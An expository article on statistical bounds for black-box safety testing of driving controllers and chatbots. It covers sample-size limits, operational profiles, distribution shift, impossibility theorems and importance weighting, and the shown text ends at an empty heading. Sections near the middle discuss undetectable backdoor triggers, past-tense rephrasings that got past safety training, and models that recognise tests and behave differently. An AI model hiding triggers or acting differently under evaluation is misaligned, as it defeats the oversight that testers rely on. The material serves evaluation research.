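# Statistical guarantees for black-box safety testing: why sampling-based verification needs assumptions about the input distribution

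## What a guarantee from sampled tests says

Black-box safety testing estimates a system's failure rate without using any knowledge of its internals. A tester runs the system on randomly drawn inputs, counts the failures, and uses the count to calculate an upper bound that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. Engineers tested the protection software of a British nuclear reactor this way in the 1990s, and the same calculation is now used to support safety claims for self-driving cars and language models. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network is too complex in this sense even when the tester has all its weights.

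One such system is a controller that drives a simulated car. Each input is a traffic scene, which specifies the car's speed, the state of the road, and what every pedestrian and other driver does over the next minute. A run fails if the car hits someone. Another such system is a chatbot, where each input is a prompt. A run fails if a fixed judge, human or machine, decides that the answer breaks a written safety rule.

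A chatbot often picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, deal with this by defining an input to include everything that affects the outcome, so that the same input always produces the same output. Under this definition, a chatbot's input includes both the prompt and the random seed.

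The tester draws inputs from a probability distribution, the test distribution $P$. The inputs that the system receives in use follow the deployment distribution $Q$. The tester chooses $P$ but usually knows $Q$ only in part.

### The claim and its two probabilities

The failure rate under $P$ is the probability that the system fails on one input drawn from $P$:

$$p_P = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\, P(x).$$

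The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}$ equals 1 if the system fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write a neural network's error rate as the sum of this indicator over inputs, weighted by each input's probability $P(x)$. The indicator depends on the system and $P(x)$ does not, so a failure rate always depends on both the system and the distribution. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe statistical verification as checking a fraction $1-\delta$ of a system's behaviours when checking all of them is impractical. That fraction also can't be determined without a distribution over behaviours.

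In full, the guarantee from a sampled test reads: with confidence $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the tests, the failure rate under $P$ is at most $b$. In symbols,

$$\Pr_{x_1,\dots,x_n \sim P}\big(p_P \le b(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The number $b$, which the tester computes from the results, is an upper confidence bound.

This claim contains two probabilities that readers often confuse. The failure rate is the chance that the system fails on the next input, and the confidence is how often a set of tests drawn in this way leads to a true bound. Suppose a thousand teams each run 3,000 tests on copies of one system whose true failure rate under $P$ is 0.1%. A typical team sees about three failures, but $0.999^{3000}$ is 0.0497, so around fifty teams see none. Those fifty report a false bound, just under 0.1%, while the other teams report higher bounds that are correct. The 95% describes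 how often the procedure gives a correct bound across all the teams, whereas the chance that the next run is safe is 99.9% for every team.

### The bound

The case without failures needs only a few lines. Write $p$ for $p_P$. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, and since the draws are independent, all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Choose $b$ so that $(1-b)^n = \alpha$, which gives

$$b = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

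A tester announces that the failure rate is at most $b$ if all $n$ tests pass. This announcement is false only if the true rate is above $b$, and in that case the probability that all $n$ tests pass is less than $\alpha$. So the probability of a false announcement is less than $\alpha$, whatever the true rate is.

With 3,000 tests, no failure and 95% confidence, $b = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} = 0.0998\%$, or about 0.1%. For large $n$, $b$ is close to $-\ln(\alpha)/n$, which at 95% confidence is almost exactly $3/n$. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same bound therefore takes about one and a half times as many tests, while lowering the bound by a factor of ten at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

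If $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the tester solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \alpha$$

for $b$. The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer when the failure rate is $b$, and for $k=0$ it shrinks to $(1-b)^n$. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95% bound from 0.100% to 0.158%, two raise it to 0.210% and three to 0.258%. A tester who observes a failure rate of exactly 0.1% can thus promise only about a quarter of a percent.

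The best-known figure of this kind comes from nuclear safety, where engineers count "demands", the occasions on which a protection system has to act. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives it as a standard exercise. If a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, its failure probability is below 0.1% per demand, with 99% confidence. The software of the primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators accepted the system on a revised figure of one in 1,000, the same 0.1% level. Engineers ran extensive tests that were statistically representative of operation only after licensing, and these supported the revised figure with high confidence.

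The formula above gives 4,603, one more than Strigini and Littlewood's classic 4,602. They explain that their number comes from a Bayesian calculation, which treats the failure rate as a random quantity and starts by assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The classical calculation treats the failure rate as fixed but unknown, and the bound as random because it depends on which tests were drawn. The two results therefore mean different things, even though the numbers are nearly the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that in the classical sense, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. Bishop and colleagues interpret their 99% as a probability of 0.01 that the failure rate exceeds 0.1%, which is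 the Bayesian reading and needs a prior. Both calculations depend on the test distribution in the same way, since they start from the same $(1-p_P)^n$.

The classical bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests, $n$, beforehand. A 99% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate takes 4,603 tests with no failures, or 6,636 with one. A tester who plans 4,603 tests but extends to 6,636 after seeing one failure gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% then passes about 1.6% of the time instead of 1%.

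### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Because the bound falls only as $1/n$, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. That may be feasible for a function that runs in a microsecond, but it is infeasible for a system that must run in real time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Less testing is needed if the system rarely receives inputs in use but each input can be tested quickly, because each input can then be allowed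 a higher probability of failure. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and sixteen days for one that receives one input a month. Flight controllers, however, receive at least ten inputs a second, and that rate cannot be lowered to make testing easier.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, arrive at a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure survives a further $t$ hours with probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so it has an even chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours. To expect a median of a billion hours to the next failure, this observer must first see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one. A shorter test is enough only for someone who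 already had strong grounds to believe the system was reliable. Civil aviation asked for reliability of this order, with fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

Cheaper computing has since moved the limit. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that engineers can now simulate very long tests, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method for detecting failures can be trusted. They also object to colleagues who say they set a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had shown how much failure-free operation a given claim requires and left readers to decide whether they could afford that much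 testing.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues take a probability of $10^{-10}$ of a fatal event per mile as a plausible safety target. By the formula above, demonstrating this at 95% confidence would require thirty billion miles without a fatality. As of 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is about a third of the requirement, but those miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

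### What the derivation uses

The argument above assumes that the system stays fixed, the judge is correct, and the draws are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about.

Systems often change during or after testing. Strigini and Littlewood report that in some nuclear applications, assessors treat a changed program as a new one and restart its evaluation from zero. Developers of self-driving cars update their software during road testing, and a chatbot's provider may change its instructions between the test and the release. Strictly speaking, failure-free runs are evidence only about the version that was tested.

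If the judge catches each failure only with probability $O$, the tests measure $O \cdot p$ instead of the failure rate $p$, so the upper bound on $p$ has to grow by a factor of $1/O$. For example, if the judge catches half of the harmful answers, 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%. This correction can be large for a chatbot, and the tester has to estimate $O$ to apply it.

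Multiplying the probabilities of passing each test to get $(1-p)^n$ requires the tests to be independent. Correlated tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Flight-control software reads its sensors many times a second, and successive readings are strongly correlated, so Strigini and Littlewood often count a whole stretch of flight as a single input.

The condition on the distribution enters at one line, the probability that a single test passes:

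$$\Pr(\text{test } i \text{ passes}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ passes}\}\,\Pr(x_i = x) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ passes}\}\,P(x) = 1-p_P.$$

The second equality replaces the chance that the tester draws $x$ with $P(x)$. The later steps (taking the $n$th power, comparing with $\alpha$, and solving for $b$) are arithmetic on $p_P$. To make a claim about deployment, we would need $1-p_Q$ at the end of that line, which means using $Q(x)$ in place of $P(x)$. Nothing in the test justifies that substitution if the two distributions differ.

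Suppose the chatbot fails on every prompt in Welsh and on no others. If 0.1% of prompts in the test distribution $P$ are in Welsh, the failure rate under $P$ is 0.1%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for that rate at least 95% of the time. In a service where a fifth of the prompts are in Welsh, the failure rate is 20%, and the bound doesn't cover it because the service's prompts don't follow $P$.

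### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning made it common, and they responded by making $P$ as close to $Q$ as they could. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to determine an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use a system. The profile gives a tester a probability for each possible input. If the tests follow the profile, the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

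According to Strigini and Littlewood, Musa found that building the operational profile was the largest cost of the approach, taking between one person-week and one person-year depending on the project, and about two person-months for a team of ten. The effort goes into finding out what users do. For a system that controls a physical plant, engineers can often say how frequently each situation arises. For a product with human users, forecasts made before release are often wrong because people use new functions in ways nobody planned. Adding a feature can also change how often they use the old ones. A profile of the average user may not match any actual user, in which case the failure rates that individuals experience will vary around the reported rate.

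Strigini and Littlewood write that an inaccurate profile can, in theory, make the estimate radically wrong, with any value between 0 and 1. Some authors hold that the errors likely in practice do little harm, but Strigini and Littlewood judge that there is too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations are safe. The effect of an error also depends on how low a failure rate is claimed. Suppose a profile leaves out situations that make up one in 100,000 real uses, and the system fails in all of them. Against a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, the omission adds only 1%. Against a claim of one in a million, it makes the true rate more than ten times the stated one. So even a tester with unlimited time could not establish very low rates just by running more tests, because the profile would have to be accurate to the same number of decimal places.

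### Distributions in the world and distributions on paper

An operational profile is meant to describe a distribution that exists whether or not anyone tests the system, such as the traffic on a city's roads or the prompts that people type. Such a distribution is natural in the sense that a tester can sample from it, for instance by drawing from logs, and can be mistaken about it. Testers construct many other test distributions themselves, often by giving each parameter of a scene a range and sampling uniformly over the resulting box.

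For the driving controller, let the box consist of the car's speed (0 to 100 km/h), the gap to a pedestrian and the grip of the road. Suppose the controller fails exactly when the speed is in the top tenth of its range and the gap and grip are each in the bottom tenth of theirs. This corner fills $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of the box, so the failure rate under uniform sampling is 0.1%. The Clopper–Pearson bound fully applies to this rate because a random number generator can draw from exactly this distribution. But the rate is a share of the box's volume, and speeds, gaps and grip are not uniformly distributed on real roads.

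The failure rate also depends on the choice of units. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a second tester might reasonably sample the square uniformly. The fastest tenth of the speeds then takes up 19% of the range instead of 10%, and the same controller has a failure rate of 0.19% over the same box.

A tester who draws prompts at random from a collection of known attacks on chatbots is in the same position, as is someone who certifies a language model using prompts from a template. The sampling is sound, and the only doubt is whether the results for $P$ hold for $Q$. With a natural distribution, there is also some doubt about the sampling itself. Last spring's logs are a fair sample of last spring's prompts, but a tester who relies on them assumes that users have not changed since.

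Simulators often lie between the two. Corso and colleagues explain that engineers either build the model that generates disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping out, from expert knowledge or learn it from data. Tests in such a simulator are exact draws from the model, but the bound carries over to the road only if the model gives dangerous scenes about the right probability. These scenes are rare, so recorded traffic contains the fewest examples of them.

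## Why no number of tests covers every input distribution

A tester who doubts that $P$ resembles $Q$ might ask for a bound that holds under every distribution at once. For a deterministic system, such a bound is all or nothing. Suppose one input makes the system fail. A distribution that puts all its probability on that input gives a failure rate of 1. If no input makes the system fail, the rate is 0 under every distribution. In symbols,

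$$\sup_Q\, p_Q = \max_x \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), on making decisions that hold up under a whole set of distributions, gives the general result that the worst expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the worst loss at any single point in that set.

A modest bound is therefore as hard to establish as a strict one. Anyone who shows that the failure rate is below 50% under every distribution has shown that no input fails, and showing this by running the system requires running every input. There are $10^{40}$ ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and infinitely many traffic scenes with continuous speeds and distances. Corso and colleagues make the same point about black-box methods in general. They contrast these methods with formal verification, which can prove the absence of failures by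 reasoning from a model of the system but often does not scale to large systems.

Randomness in the system reduces this problem only slightly. If a chatbot draws its random seed the same way in testing and in use, only the distribution of prompts can shift, and the highest failure rate under any such shift is the failure rate on the worst prompt. That rate can be any number between 0 and 1, but the tester may never have drawn that prompt.

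### A feature that the tests rarely contain

A much milder shift than the same fatal input repeated forever, which no real service receives, is enough to defeat the bound. Suppose the driving controller fails in every scene with snow on the road and in no other. If snow appears in 1 of 10,000 test scenes, but the operator then sells the car in a region where half of all winter scenes have snow, the controller will fail in half of those winter scenes. The snow example comes from *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), which also describes a chatbot that rarely receives toxic language in tests but constantly receives it from some users.

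The chance that 3,000 tests contain no snow is $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. A tester who sees no failures reports with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. That bound holds under $P$, where the failure rate is 0.01%, but not in winter deployment, where it is 50%.

About 22% of testers would see exactly one failure and 4% would see more. Their bounds would be a little higher but still far below 50%. A failing scene is more useful to these testers than the bound, because if they notice the snow, they can run more scenes like it.

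A larger test would probably have caught this dangerous feature, but the tester doesn't know how rare it is. The table keeps the deployment failure rate at 50% and varies only how often snow appears in the tests.

| Share of test scenes with snow | Chance that 3,000 tests contain none | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | about 30,000 |
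| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | about 3 million |

For any $n$, $n$ tests drawn from $P$ will miss a feature with frequency $0.3/n$ under $P$ about 74% of the time, and that feature could have any frequency in deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for drawing conclusions about deployment from tests: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and results that generalise beyond the particular inputs tested. Drawing more inputs from $P$ increases the sample size but does not change the mismatch between $P$ and $Q$.

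### The two-point argument

Srivastava generalizes this kind of example into a theorem about every method of estimating the deployment failure rate from tests. The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard technique in statistics. It constructs two systems that look nearly the same in testing but differ greatly in deployment, then shows that no method can accurately estimate both failure rates.

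The first system is safe, and the second gives the same outputs except on a set of trigger inputs, such as scenes with snow. An input drawn from $P$ is a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and an input drawn from $Q$ is a trigger with probability at least $\delta$. The loss on each input is between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the second system's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on all other inputs. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and the second system fails on every trigger and nowhere else, then $L = 1$. The tester draws $n$ independent inputs from $P$ and sees only the outputs.

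1. Run both systems on the same test input. Their outputs can differ only if the input is a trigger, which has probability at most $\varepsilon$. The total variation distance between the two systems' outputs (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event) is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Run both on the same $n$ inputs. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ no input is a trigger and all the outputs agree, so the total variation distance between the two full sets of results is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$.
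3. In deployment the failure rates of the two systems differ by at least $\delta L$.
4. Let a fair coin decide which system the tester receives. If the tester's estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two deployment rates, it is off by at least $\delta L/2$. Even the best method of telling the systems apart goes wrong with probability $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the distance in step 2, and this is at least $\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

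Multiplying the two quantities in the last step gives the average error over the coin flip, and the error on the worse of the two systems is at least the average. So for any estimator $\hat R$ of the deployment rate $R$,

$$\inf_{\hat R}\ \sup_{\text{both systems}} \mathbb{E}\,|\hat R - R| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For the snow example, $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, which gives $0.125 \times 0.741 \approx 0.093$. Any estimate is off by more than nine percentage points on average for at least one of the two systems.

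The constant is conservative, and in this small example the best possible estimate is easy to find. A tester who sees a failure knows that the system is unsafe and reports 50%. After clean tests, the tester reports some number $r$. The expected error is $r$ if the system is safe and $0.74(0.5 - r)$ if it is unsafe, because the unsafe system passes 74% of the time. The larger of these errors is smallest when they are equal, at $r \approx 21\%$, so no method can guarantee an expected error below 21 points.

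The same pair of systems also limits how low an upper confidence bound on the deployment rate can be. A procedure that reports a bound below 50% after 3,000 clean tests is wrong for the unsafe system at least 74% of the time, but a 95% bound may be wrong at most 5% of the time. A valid bound after clean tests must therefore be at least 50%, or 100% if the dangerous feature could make up all of deployment.

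Knowing $Q$ would not by itself help this tester. The proof holds even if the tester knows both candidate systems and the exact share of snow in deployment, as long as all the tests are drawn from $P$ and snow is rare under $P$. Knowing $Q$ becomes useful when the tester uses it to change which inputs to run.

### Testers who choose their inputs

In practice, red teams, who attack a system to find its failures, choose each prompt based on the system's previous answers. Srivastava proves a second bound that covers this kind of testing, but it is much weaker than the first.

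The construction scatters the triggers so that no clue leads to them. A random function $h$ gives every input a number between 0 and 1, in such a way that the numbers of any $n$ inputs are independent. An input is a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. Each new input the tester tries is then a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however cleverly the tester chose it, and the chance of finding at least one trigger in $n$ tries is at most $n\varepsilon$. If the tester finds none, the results are identical for the safe and the unsafe system. The expected error is at least

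$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-n\varepsilon).$$

In the running example, this comes to $0.000025 \times 0.7 = 0.0000175$, or less than two thousandths of a percent. This is about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for passive testers because $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$.

The replacement is unavoidable in this construction. Any given input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, and this stays true after averaging over deployment inputs:

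$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[Q(\text{triggers})\big] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\Pr\big(h(x) < \varepsilon\big) = \varepsilon.$$

The average is the same for every $Q$ fixed before $h$ is drawn. Randomly scattered triggers are therefore as rare in deployment as in testing, on average, and the unsafe system's expected deployment failure rate is only $\varepsilon$. For 3,000 tests, the largest error the formula gives for any $\varepsilon$ is $1/(16n)$, about 0.002%. The ordinary upper bound from 3,000 clean tests is already 0.1%, so this theorem adds little to a tester's uncertainty.

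Triggers can be rare in tests but common in use only if the deployment distribution favours them. Weather can make snow common in deployment, but snow is an obvious thing for a human tester to try. Srivastava's cryptographic result describes triggers that are both common in use and hard for a tester to find. It assumes that there are functions nobody can feasibly invert without a secret key. If so, there is a system for which every deployment input is a trigger made with the key. A tester who has neither the key nor a way to compute the function can do only negligibly better than guess whether the system is safe.

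Outside such constructions, a tester's knowledge of where failures tend to occur can replace thousands of random tests. In an illustrative example, Kaur compares a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones with a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful answer. This advantage disappears if the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of system.

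### How far the worst case reaches

These theorems concern the worst system that fits their assumptions. Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) points out that many machine-learning models handle inputs quite unlike their training data well, even though theory rarely guarantees high accuracy there. A system can pass a test of 3,000 inputs without a failure and still fail 50% of the time in deployment, but the theorems don't show how often this happens.

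Someone who wants to state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of deployment runs fail has to rule out the case where a model passes its tests but fails more often than that in deployment. The tests alone don't provide grounds for ruling it out. Milder versions of this case occur in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which simple rephrasings of harmful prompts, such as putting them in the past tense, got around a model's safety training. A test set written in the present tense would contain few such prompts. Some models can also recognise tests, so their behaviour could differ between testing and deployment.

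The least realistic assumption seems to be that the tester has no access to deployment. Developers replacing an old version of a product have records of how people used it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such records at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the rates predicted this way had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates measured after release.

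For GPT-5.4, they also separated the sources of error by running the model in the same simulated environment on conversations from the previous deployment and on conversations from its own. Changing only the conversations shifted the rate of any category by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest prediction error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 replies and measured at 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how faithfully the simulation reproduced the model's tools.

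A factor of 2.5 is far smaller than the factor of 5,000 by which snow becomes more common in the example. But the two deployments were successive versions of one product, and many rates hardly changed between them. Predicting that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation, which did better mainly in the categories that changed most. The sample also left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover a shift towards any of those uses.

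A good record of past predictions also does not guarantee that future ones will be accurate. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) makes this point about methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples. Experiments support these methods on past distribution shifts, but users assume, usually without saying so, that future shifts will be of the same kind.

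### The bound from domain adaptation

Learning theorists had for years studied a closely related problem called domain adaptation, in which a classifier trained on labelled examples from a source distribution must work on a target distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds the classifier's target error by its source error plus terms for the difference between the two domains.

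Their result carries over to safety testing with a small change of roles. Let $P$ be the source and $Q$ the target, let the label of an input be whether the system fails on it, and take as the classifier the rule "the system never fails". This rule is wrong exactly on the failing inputs, so its source error is $p_P$ and its target error is $p_Q$. Their first bound adds to the source error twice the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, plus a term for labels that differ between the domains, which is zero for a fixed system and judge. Since failure is itself an event, a single total variation distance is enough here:

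$$p_Q \le p_P + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

If $P$ and $Q$ differ only in their share of snow, the distance is $0.5 - 0.0001 = 0.4999$. Adding the true test failure rate of 0.0001 gives exactly 50%, so the inequality cannot be improved in this case. Nearly all of the 50% comes from the distance, which the tests do not measure.

Total variation distance has two drawbacks. No one can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference between $P$ and $Q$, including those that have nothing to do with failures. Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors therefore consider only differences that matter to a limited class $H$ of classifiers. In the testing version, $H$ is a set of rules that predict from an input whether the system will fail, and it includes the rule "never fails". Apart from a correction for finite samples, their second bound reads

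$$p_Q \le p_P + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) + \lambda.$$

Half the discrepancy $d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in the probability that two rules from $H$ disagree. A tester can estimate the discrepancy without judging any outputs, by collecting inputs from both distributions and training a classifier to tell them apart. The better a sufficiently simple classifier does, the larger the discrepancy. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error on $P$ and $Q$ of the joint predictor, the rule in $H$ with the lowest combined error.

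The choice of $H$ determines which term of the bound is large. If $H$ contains the rule "fails on snow", that rule is perfect on both distributions and $\lambda$ is 0, but half the discrepancy is at least 0.4999. If $H$ contains only "never fails" and "always fails", the discrepancy is 0 because no rule in $H$ distinguishes snow from dry road, but $\lambda$ is 0.5001. The bound is at least 50% in both cases. To know that $\lambda$ is small, the tester needs either outcomes on deployment inputs or an assumption about them.

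*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a better learning algorithm does not remove the need for either condition. In one of its constructions, the source distribution covers the odd-numbered points on a finely divided line and the target covers the even-numbered ones. Simple rules that split the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two distributions. The proof is again a two-point argument, using two labellings that agree on every odd point and disagree on every even one. The learner gets labels only for odd points, so its data are the same under both. Any classifier's target errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so under at least one of them the learner has an error of 50% or more at least half the time, however large the samples.

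In these constructions each input has the same correct label in both domains, a condition known as covariate shift. Much work on domain adaptation relies on this condition, but it does not make up for a large discrepancy or a large $\lambda$. In safety testing, the condition holds automatically if the system and the judge stay fixed, since a scene that causes a crash in testing also causes one in use, but it doesn't show whether an untested scene would cause a crash.

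*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) brings the result closer to testing, because the classifier is already given and the task is only to estimate its accuracy. Even full knowledge of the source distribution and of the target's unlabelled inputs does not determine that accuracy without an assumption about the kind of shift. The same data imply one error rate if only the frequencies of inputs have changed, and another if the frequencies of labels have changed.

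Safety testers have one advantage over learners in domain adaptation, who may have plenty of target inputs but no labels for them. A tester with a sample of deployment inputs can run the system on them and have the judge label the results.

### Knowledge that can restore a guarantee

Sampling deployment inputs is the most direct remedy. By a standard inequality, 185 independent deployment inputs are enough to estimate the deployment failure rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, however rare the dangerous feature was in the original tests. Srivastava also analyses testers who use a probe to read from the system's internals whether a trigger is present. The theorem's guarantee requires nearly 10,000 deployment inputs for the same accuracy, even with a perfect probe. A tester with that many inputs could estimate the failure rate without the probe by running the system on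 them.

Before release, a tester may have no such sample but still know a limit on the shift. If no input is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, then $p_Q$ is at most ten times $p_P$, and 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 1%. If snow is 5,000 times as common in deployment, the same multiplication gives a number above 100%. The limit has to come from knowledge of the deployment, such as how much past deployments differed from one another. Relying on past deployments assumes that the next one will resemble them.

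Other remedies concern the system. If similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, testing one input also gives information about similar ones. An operator can restrict the deployment conditions instead of predicting them, for instance by having a car disable self-driving when it detects snow. The guarantee then depends on how reliably the car detects snow. Srivastava recommends combining tests with constraints on the system's design, safeguards in training, inspection of its internals and monitoring after release.

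The simplest case is when the tester knows how often each relevant condition occurs in deployment. If half of all scenes have snow, the tester can run snowy and dry scenes separately, which would show the failure in the first snowy scene, and then average the two failure rates.

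## Reweighting test results when the deployment mix is known

A tester who knows how often each kind of input occurs in deployment can correct for a test set with a different mix. The correction, called importance weighting, weights each test result by its input's probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing.

### The density ratio

Write $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ for the density ratio of an input $x$. Multiplying and dividing each term of the deployment failure rate by $P(x)$ gives

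$$p_Q = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\big].$$

This step requires $P(x) > 0$ for every failing input that can occur in deployment. The right side is an average over the test distribution, so a tester can estimate it by summing the weights of the failed tests and dividing by $n$. For continuous inputs such as speeds, probability densities replace probabilities. Weighted conformal prediction applies the same ratio to calibration data.

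Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on pictures taken there is 90.7%. Both testers would have got this figure if they had weighted their results by the true proportions. Weighting removes the bias, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of dog pictures. The first tester's weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, the same as 335 pictures in the right proportions would give.

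If no test fails, the weighted estimate is zero for every deployment mix, so the tester needs an upper bound instead. Suppose $w(x) \le \Gamma$ for every input. Then

$$p_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\big] \le \Gamma\, p_P.$$

Since $\Gamma$ is a fixed number, multiplying a 95% upper bound on $p_P$ by $\Gamma$ gives a 95% upper bound on $p_Q$. The inequality holds with equality if all failures fall on inputs whose ratio is $\Gamma$. A tester who doesn't know where the failures are has to allow for that case.

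### Two bounds from the same tests

Suppose the driving controller passes 2,700 tests in clear weather and 300 in snow, and half of all deployment scenes have snow. Suppose also that the test scenes in each kind of weather are typical of deployment scenes in that weather. Snow makes up 10% of the tests and 50% of deployment, so its density ratio is 5. The ratio for clear weather is $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. The larger ratio gives $\Gamma = 5$, so 3,000 clean tests support a bound of $5 \times 0.1\% = 0.5\%$.

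Another tester might compute a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each kind of weather and average the two. To have 95% confidence that both bounds hold, this tester computes each at 97.5%, because the two chances of error then add up to at most 5%:

$$\tfrac12\big(1-0.025^{1/2700}\big) + \tfrac12\big(1-0.025^{1/300}\big) = \tfrac12(0.137\%) + \tfrac12(1.222\%) \approx 0.68\%.$$

Part of the difference comes from the higher confidence level, which raises the contribution of snow from 0.50% to 0.61%. The other 0.07% comes from clear weather, because the sum sets both failure rates to their upper limits at once. A controller with both rates at their limits would pass all 3,000 tests with a probability of only $0.025 \times 0.025$, or 0.06%. The ratio bound only has to cover controllers that pass all the tests at least 5% of the time, and the worst of these fail only in snow.

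Separate bounds are more useful when a test fails, because they depend on where it failed. One failure in snow raises the weighted sum of the bounds to 0.99%, while one in clear weather raises it only to 0.71%. The ratio bound is 0.79% in both cases. Jaworski and Zieliński (2019), in *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions*, construct an interval directly for the weighted sum of the proportions instead of adding separate limits, with coverage at or above the stated level.

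### A bound for mismatched profiles

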